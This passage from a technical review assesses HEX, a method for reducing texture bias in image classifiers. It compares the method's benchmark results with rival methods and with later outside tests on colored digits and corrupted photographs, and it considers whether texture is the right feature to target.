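| Average | 67.0% | 70.3% | 70.2% | 69.5% | 3.2 points |

HEX came within 0.1 points of Fusion, the method from *Best sources forward*. Fusion trains one classifier per domain and weights their predictions according to which domain a test image most resembles. It needs domain labels for training and HEX does not, so a near tie is a good result for HEX. Wang and colleagues say Fusion is roughly three times bigger because it uses three AlexNets. But *Best sources forward* describes classifiers that share every parameter except those of the last layer, so the real difference in size is much smaller.

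HEX gained only 2.3 points on sketches, while Fusion gained 6.1. HEX's gain is surprisingly small because sketches have little of the texture found in photographs and paintings, so a network that has stopped relying on texture should improve most on them. The two-stage training may be partly responsible, since the frozen layers had learned their features without HEX, which could only change how the top classifier used them.

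HEX may not account for the whole gain of 3.2 points. The AlexNet figures match those in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, which used a different training procedure. The HEX paper does not include a fair control, which would use the same two stages with ordinary training in the second.

The HEX paper understates the score of another competing method, MLDG, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning to Generalize*. MLDG treats some of the training domains as a mock test and favors changes to the network that help on those too. The HEX paper lists its average as 67.4%, but that row matches a weaker variant of the method. The main version averaged 70.0%, with 59.0% on sketches. HEX's lead over MLDG is therefore about 0.2 points instead of 2.8, and MLDG was better on sketches.

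### What information the rivals used

None of the competing methods in the two benchmark comparisons had data from the test domain, despite the wording of the full paper's abstract. The domain separation network (DSN), which scored 67.3% on PACS, and DANN were originally domain adaptation methods. But Shankar and colleagues kept the test angle out of DANN's training data, and *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* describes adapting DSN to the generalization task. The results therefore don't show how well either method performs when it has data from the test domain.

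CrossGrad, Fusion, MLDG and L-CNN are generalization methods that use domain labels. L-CNN, introduced alongside PACS, separates what the domains share from what is specific to each, and it averaged 69.2%. The benchmarks therefore support the conference abstract's narrower claim that HEX roughly matched such methods without the labels. That advantage is not unique to HEX on rotated digits, where LabelGrad reached 95.2%, also without domain labels.

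### Unstable training

Neither benchmark comparison has error bars, although the Office and synthetic experiments do. The two 2017 papers on PACS give some idea of the missing uncertainty, because both report results for a plain AlexNet trained on the combined source domains. The average accuracies were close, at 67.05% and 67.24%, but the accuracies on individual domains differed by 1.0 to 1.6 points. The gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 points between Fusion, HEX and MLDG are too small to rank them.

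Wang and colleagues report that HEX's performance sometimes fluctuates dramatically during training, so error bars matter more for it than for a stable method. They therefore chose the model with the highest validation accuracy, which they say generally beat the competing methods. In the facial expression experiment, however, the validation images had the same correlation between background and expression as the training images, so the chosen model could have scored well by using the background.

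In notes accompanying their code, Wang, He and colleagues advise users to train a network normally first and then fine-tune it with HEX. They also report that the NGLCM's starting values matter more than its later training, and suggest freezing the module if those values cause numerical instability. This advice weakens the case for a trainable texture module and is consistent with the weak training signal that the module's thresholds receive. They also acknowledge that HEX seems hard to apply to other tasks, especially in larger experiments, and that it may fail on superficial features the NGLCM cannot handle.

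## How did HEX fare in later tests, and what are the main criticisms?

Three outside groups tested HEX in 2020 and 2021, each comparing it with a method of their own. In their training sets, a misleading feature matched the class in at least 95% of the images. This was harsher than HEX's own experiment on facial expressions, where the correlation between background and expression was at most 0.9. The groups then tested the networks on images in which the feature no longer reliably indicated the class. In the three papers' main comparisons, HEX scored below the baseline in 22 of 25 settings.

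### Digits on colored backgrounds

In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2020), Bahng, Chun and colleagues gave each of the ten MNIST digits its own background color. Each training image had its digit's color with probability ρ and one of the other nine colors otherwise. In the unbiased test set, color was unrelated to the digit, so a network that recognized only colors would score 10%.

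Their own method, ReBias, trains a second network that examines one pixel at a time, so it can learn colors but not shapes. ReBias penalizes the main network for any statistical dependence on the second one, including the nonlinear kind that HEX's projection can miss. The table shows accuracy on the unbiased test set, averaged over three runs.

| ρ in training | Baseline | HEX | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|
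| 0.990 | 89.1% | 24.7% | 88.1% |
| 0.995 | 72.1% | 19.7% | 76.0% |
| 0.997 | 33.4% | 16.6% | 64.2% |
| 0.999 | 10.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Average | 51.2% | 18.0% | 62.7% |

Bahng and colleagues attribute HEX's result to its definition of bias as whatever the NGLCM captures, which they believe does not include color. That would explain why HEX did not improve on ordinary training, but not why it scored 24.7% where ordinary training reached 89.1%.

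HEX also did badly when the test images had the same color scheme as the training images, averaging 74.1% while the baseline got everything right. A network that used only color would have scored at least 99%, so the HEX network had learned neither the colors nor the digits well. This suggests that the training went wrong.

### Corrupted photographs

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested HEX in *Learning from Failure* on one color bias and two versions of what they call a texture bias. The color bias was in Colored MNIST, where the digits themselves were colored. The texture bias was in Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes usually had its own kind of image corruption. The first version used effects such as snow, fog and JPEG compression, and the second used mostly noise and blur.

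They varied the share of bias-aligned training images, in which the color or damage matched the class in the usual way. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test sets, again averaged over three runs.

| Aligned share | Colored MNIST: baseline | Colored MNIST: HEX | CIFAR-10, first version: baseline | CIFAR-10, first version: HEX | CIFAR-10, second version: baseline | CIFAR-10, second version: HEX |
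|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 45.2% | 21.7% | 41.3% | 19.3% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 30.2% | 17.8% | 28.3% | 15.6% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 52.0% | 22.7% | 16.6% | 20.7% | 14.4% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 41.4% | 17.9% | 15.4% | 17.4% | 13.6% |

In tests by Nam and colleagues, HEX clearly beat the baseline only on the version of Colored MNIST where color matched the digit in 99.5% of training images. It gained 6 points there, and Nam and colleagues' own method scored 63.4%.

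On Corrupted CIFAR-10, HEX had less than half the baseline's accuracy at the 95% setting. Nam and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the test images whose damage did not match their class. On the first version of the dataset, HEX classified 14.1% of these correctly and the baseline 39.4%. One in ten images in the unbiased test set was aligned, meaning its damage matched its class, so this figure and HEX's overall accuracy imply that it classified about 91% of the aligned images correctly. The HEX network had therefore learned to choose the class from the damage. It relied on this misleading feature more than the baseline did, although the method is meant to reduce such reliance.

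HEX still scored below the baseline when the damage was milder. At the lowest severity, with 99% of the training images aligned, HEX scored 23.9% on the first version and the baseline scored 35.4%.

### A second test on similar data

*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested HEX on its own versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. Its Corrupted CIFAR-10 combined corruption types from both earlier versions, all at the highest severity. HEX scored below the baseline at every level of bias.

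| Aligned share | Colored MNIST: baseline | Colored MNIST: HEX | Corrupted CIFAR-10: baseline | Corrupted CIFAR-10: HEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 82.2% | 74.6% | 39.4% | 16.0% |
| 98% | 65.9% | 56.9% | 30.1% | 15.2% |
| 99% | 52.1% | 43.7% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| 99.5% | 35.2% | 30.3% | 23.1% | 13.9% |

The Colored MNIST result at 99.5% contradicts HEX's one clear win. The two baselines scored almost the same, at 35.2% and 35.3%, but HEX scored 30.3% here and 41.4% in the earlier test. Both groups used a small network with three hidden layers and minibatches of 256. Their learning rates differed by a factor of ten, which may explain the gap in HEX's scores, since its training is unstable.

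On Corrupted CIFAR-10, raising the share of exceptions in the training set from 0.5% to 5% improved the baseline by 16 points but HEX by only 2.

Lee and colleagues' third dataset tested whether a network could classify photographs of faces as young or old. In all but 96 of the 19,200 training images, the women were young and the men were old. On a test set of old women and young men, HEX scored 52.8% and the baseline 56.9%, where guessing would give 50%. This result is only weak evidence about HEX's design, because HEX was built to remove texture information and gender is not a texture.

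### The bias has to be known in advance

All three groups object that methods like HEX need a person to specify the bias beforehand. Lee and colleagues say that such a method won't work well on other kinds of bias, and that finding the bias takes expensive human labor. Bahng and colleagues add that texture is especially hard to specify because nobody can list and label every possible texture. HEX avoids the labels by measuring texture with the NGLCM, but it depends on how well that module captures the texture that matters.

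Nam and colleagues provide evidence of another problem, that a person may not be able to tell which features will do harm. They trained a network to recognize objects in Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 99% of the images aligned. Its accuracy on unbiased images was 22.7%, compared with 80.0% for a network trained on unbiased data. They then trained a network to recognize the type of damage instead, with the object as the misleading feature and an equally strong correlation. Accuracy was 98.3%, only slightly below the 99.6% achieved with unbiased training data. They conclude that a bias does harm only when it is easier to learn than the real target.

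Their method, Learning from Failure, builds on this finding by training two networks at the same time. The first is trained to rely heavily on whatever is easy to learn, and the second gives more weight to the images the first gets wrong. Nobody has to name the misleading feature, but the method assumes it is easier to learn than the class.

A method that specifies a type of bias in advance can still do well. ReBias does this through its choice of second network, and it scored 70.5%, the best of six methods, on Lee and colleagues' Colored MNIST with a bias level of 99.5%. On their Corrupted CIFAR-10 at the same bias level, it scored 22.3%, slightly below the baseline's 23.1%. How well the chosen measure fits the actual bias seems to matter more than whether it was chosen in advance.

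### Were the tests fair to HEX?

One defense is that HEX was never meant to handle color. The NGLCM works on gray levels, and Wang and colleagues have warned that HEX may fail on features it cannot handle. This defense is reasonable but incomplete for the two tests with colored digits and the one with colored backgrounds, because colors usually differ in brightness, which a co-occurrence matrix records. For example, a flat background of gray level 5 adds its counts to the cell for 5–5 pairs, while a brighter one adds them to a different cell.

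The defense does not cover Corrupted CIFAR-10. Noise and blur change how much neighboring pixels differ, which is what a co-occurrence matrix measures. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the classical co-occurrence matrix did far better than chance at recognizing frequency filters. Yet HEX's largest losses in Nam and colleagues' tests were on the corrupted photographs. The minibatches of 256 images were also easily large enough for ten classes.

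HEX may have failed partly because joint training tends to push the texture module away from any texture that predicts the label, and here the damage predicted the label. This can't be the whole explanation, because it should leave HEX roughly level with the baseline, and HEX was 23 points lower in one setting.

Another defense is that the outside groups may have run HEX badly. Wang and colleagues recommend training a network normally first and then fine-tuning it with HEX. Bahng and colleagues don't mention doing this. They used the same batch size, learning rate and number of epochs for every method, and the only detail they give about their HEX setup is that they used the NGLCM in place of their own second network.

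Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, tried to reproduce the ReBias paper but could not check its HEX figures because the code for running HEX in those settings was not public. Bahng and colleagues told them that the implementation was exactly as in the original work, but the 18.0% average remains unconfirmed.

Chakraborty and Das reran the baseline. They say their results on the colored backgrounds are within 1% of the originals, but at ρ = 0.997 their baseline scored 48.6%, compared with 33.4% originally. The original figure had a standard error of 12 points, so chance could explain the difference. With the new figures, the baseline's average rises to 55.0%, which makes HEX look slightly worse.

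They also tried weaker correlations. At ρ = 0.95, the baseline reached 96.9% on unbiased images. The colored backgrounds are therefore a problem only when exceptions to the correlation are extremely rare, and a poor result in that case doesn't show how a method would do under milder bias.

Bahng and colleagues also tested for texture bias in nine classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but they left out HEX, even though this test suited it best. ReBias raised accuracy from 88.8% to 90.5% on a measure that gives more weight to unusual combinations of texture and class.

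### The authors' own later results

Poor implementation cannot explain the results that Wang and colleagues published themselves. Their 2019 follow-up introduced patch-wise adversarial regularization (PAR), which attaches a small classifier to an early layer of the network and trains it to predict the class from one small patch of the image at a time. Gradient reversal trains the early layer to make those predictions fail, so the network has to combine information from different parts of the image. PAR needs no texture formula, and it also penalizes color and any other local pattern that predicts the class.

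In a later test, researchers trained several methods on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on altered ones. Two of the alterations were the frequency filters that the HEX paper had used on digits.

| Test images | Baseline (ResNet-50) | HEX | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 87.7% | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| Negative colors | 62.8% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Random frequencies removed | 43.0% | 42.5% | 47.0% |
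| High frequencies removed | 62.4% | 61.9% | 63.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 63.6% | 66.3% |

HEX was slightly below the baseline on all four. The differences are too small to show that it did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either, even for the two frequency filters. Unlike in the outside tests, HEX didn't collapse, perhaps because the training photographs had no artificial link between texture and class.

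HEX did better on ImageNet-Sketch, a new test set of 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering the 1,000 ImageNet classes. AlexNet classified 12.0% of them correctly, HEX 12.9% and PAR 13.1%. With five guesses per image, HEX scored 26.5%, slightly ahead of PAR's 26.3% and AlexNet's 24.8%. This is the best later evidence for HEX, since sketches lack most of the texture of photographs. The result is also somewhat puzzling, because with 1,000 classes the projection needs minibatches of more than 1,000 images, and the main text does not give the size used.

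On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, HEX averaged 70.2%, PAR 71.3% and PAR's best variant 72.1%. Most of the gain came from sketches, where HEX scored 56.3% and PAR 62.6%.

The same experiments show how much PACS scores depend on details unrelated to the method. Wang and colleagues also trained PAR with the settings of a competing method, Jigen, which used a different split of the images, a different learning-rate schedule and extra data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). PAR's average rose from 71.3% to 73.1%, a bigger change than its lead over HEX, so comparisons between papers that used different settings can easily be misleading. PACS also isn't a pure test of unseen domains, because the networks start from weights learned on ImageNet and have therefore already been trained on photographs, even when photographs are the held-out domain.

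### Moving away from a named feature

In the 2021 thesis, Wang presents HEX's original results unchanged and groups the method with PAR under regularization "by learning through superficial features". Both methods train a part of the network to capture an unwanted signal and then counteract it. HEX requires a person to define that signal more narrowly, with a formula for texture, while PAR relies only on the assumption that small patches should not determine the class.

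The thesis also explores data augmentation, in which a person chooses ways of altering an image that should not affect its class, and training penalizes the network when its output changes. One version searches for the alteration that causes the largest error. Wang tested this version on the nine-class ImageNet task from the ReBias paper, where it scored 91.6% on the texture-weighted measure, compared with 90.5% for ReBias. The comparison again omitted HEX, although the task tests for texture bias.

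A later chapter proves a limit on the error of a model trained on data with known superficial features. It uses this result to motivate the self-challenging algorithm, which doesn't require those features to be known. Lee and colleagues say the algorithm assumes that features with high gradients, meaning those to which the training error is most sensitive, account for the shortcuts. The algorithm thus drops the prior belief about texture on which HEX was built.

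Wang's thesis still leaves some role for human judgment. It ends with Robustar, a program that lets people inspect how a classifier makes its decisions and mark the superficial features it uses. People can then identify these features after seeing what the network has learned, instead of having to guess them before training.

### Is texture the right target?

Geirhos and colleagues presented an experiment at the same conference as HEX that forced networks to classify images by either the shape of one object or the texture of another. The results seemed to support HEX's decision to target texture. Burgert and colleagues argued in 2025 that such a forced choice is a flawed measure. They instead suppressed shape, texture and color in turn and compared how well people and networks performed without each. They found that CNNs are not inherently biased toward texture and rely mainly on local shape,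 meaning the shapes of small parts of an object. Modern training strategies and network designs substantially reduced this reliance.

If this is right, HEX removes a cue that matters less to ordinary photograph classifiers than Wang and colleagues believed. A co-occurrence matrix cannot capture local shapes such as the outline of an eye or a wheel, but PAR penalizes such shapes when they predict the class. This may help explain why PAR did better than HEX on altered photographs, although those experiments were not designed to test it.

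The finding does not apply equally to every kind of image. Burgert and colleagues found that medical imaging models depended more on color and remote sensing models more on texture. HEX may still not suit remote sensing, because texture is often part of what defines the class in aerial photographs. The dispute also does not explain HEX's failures on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the networks clearly did learn to use the corruption as a shortcut.
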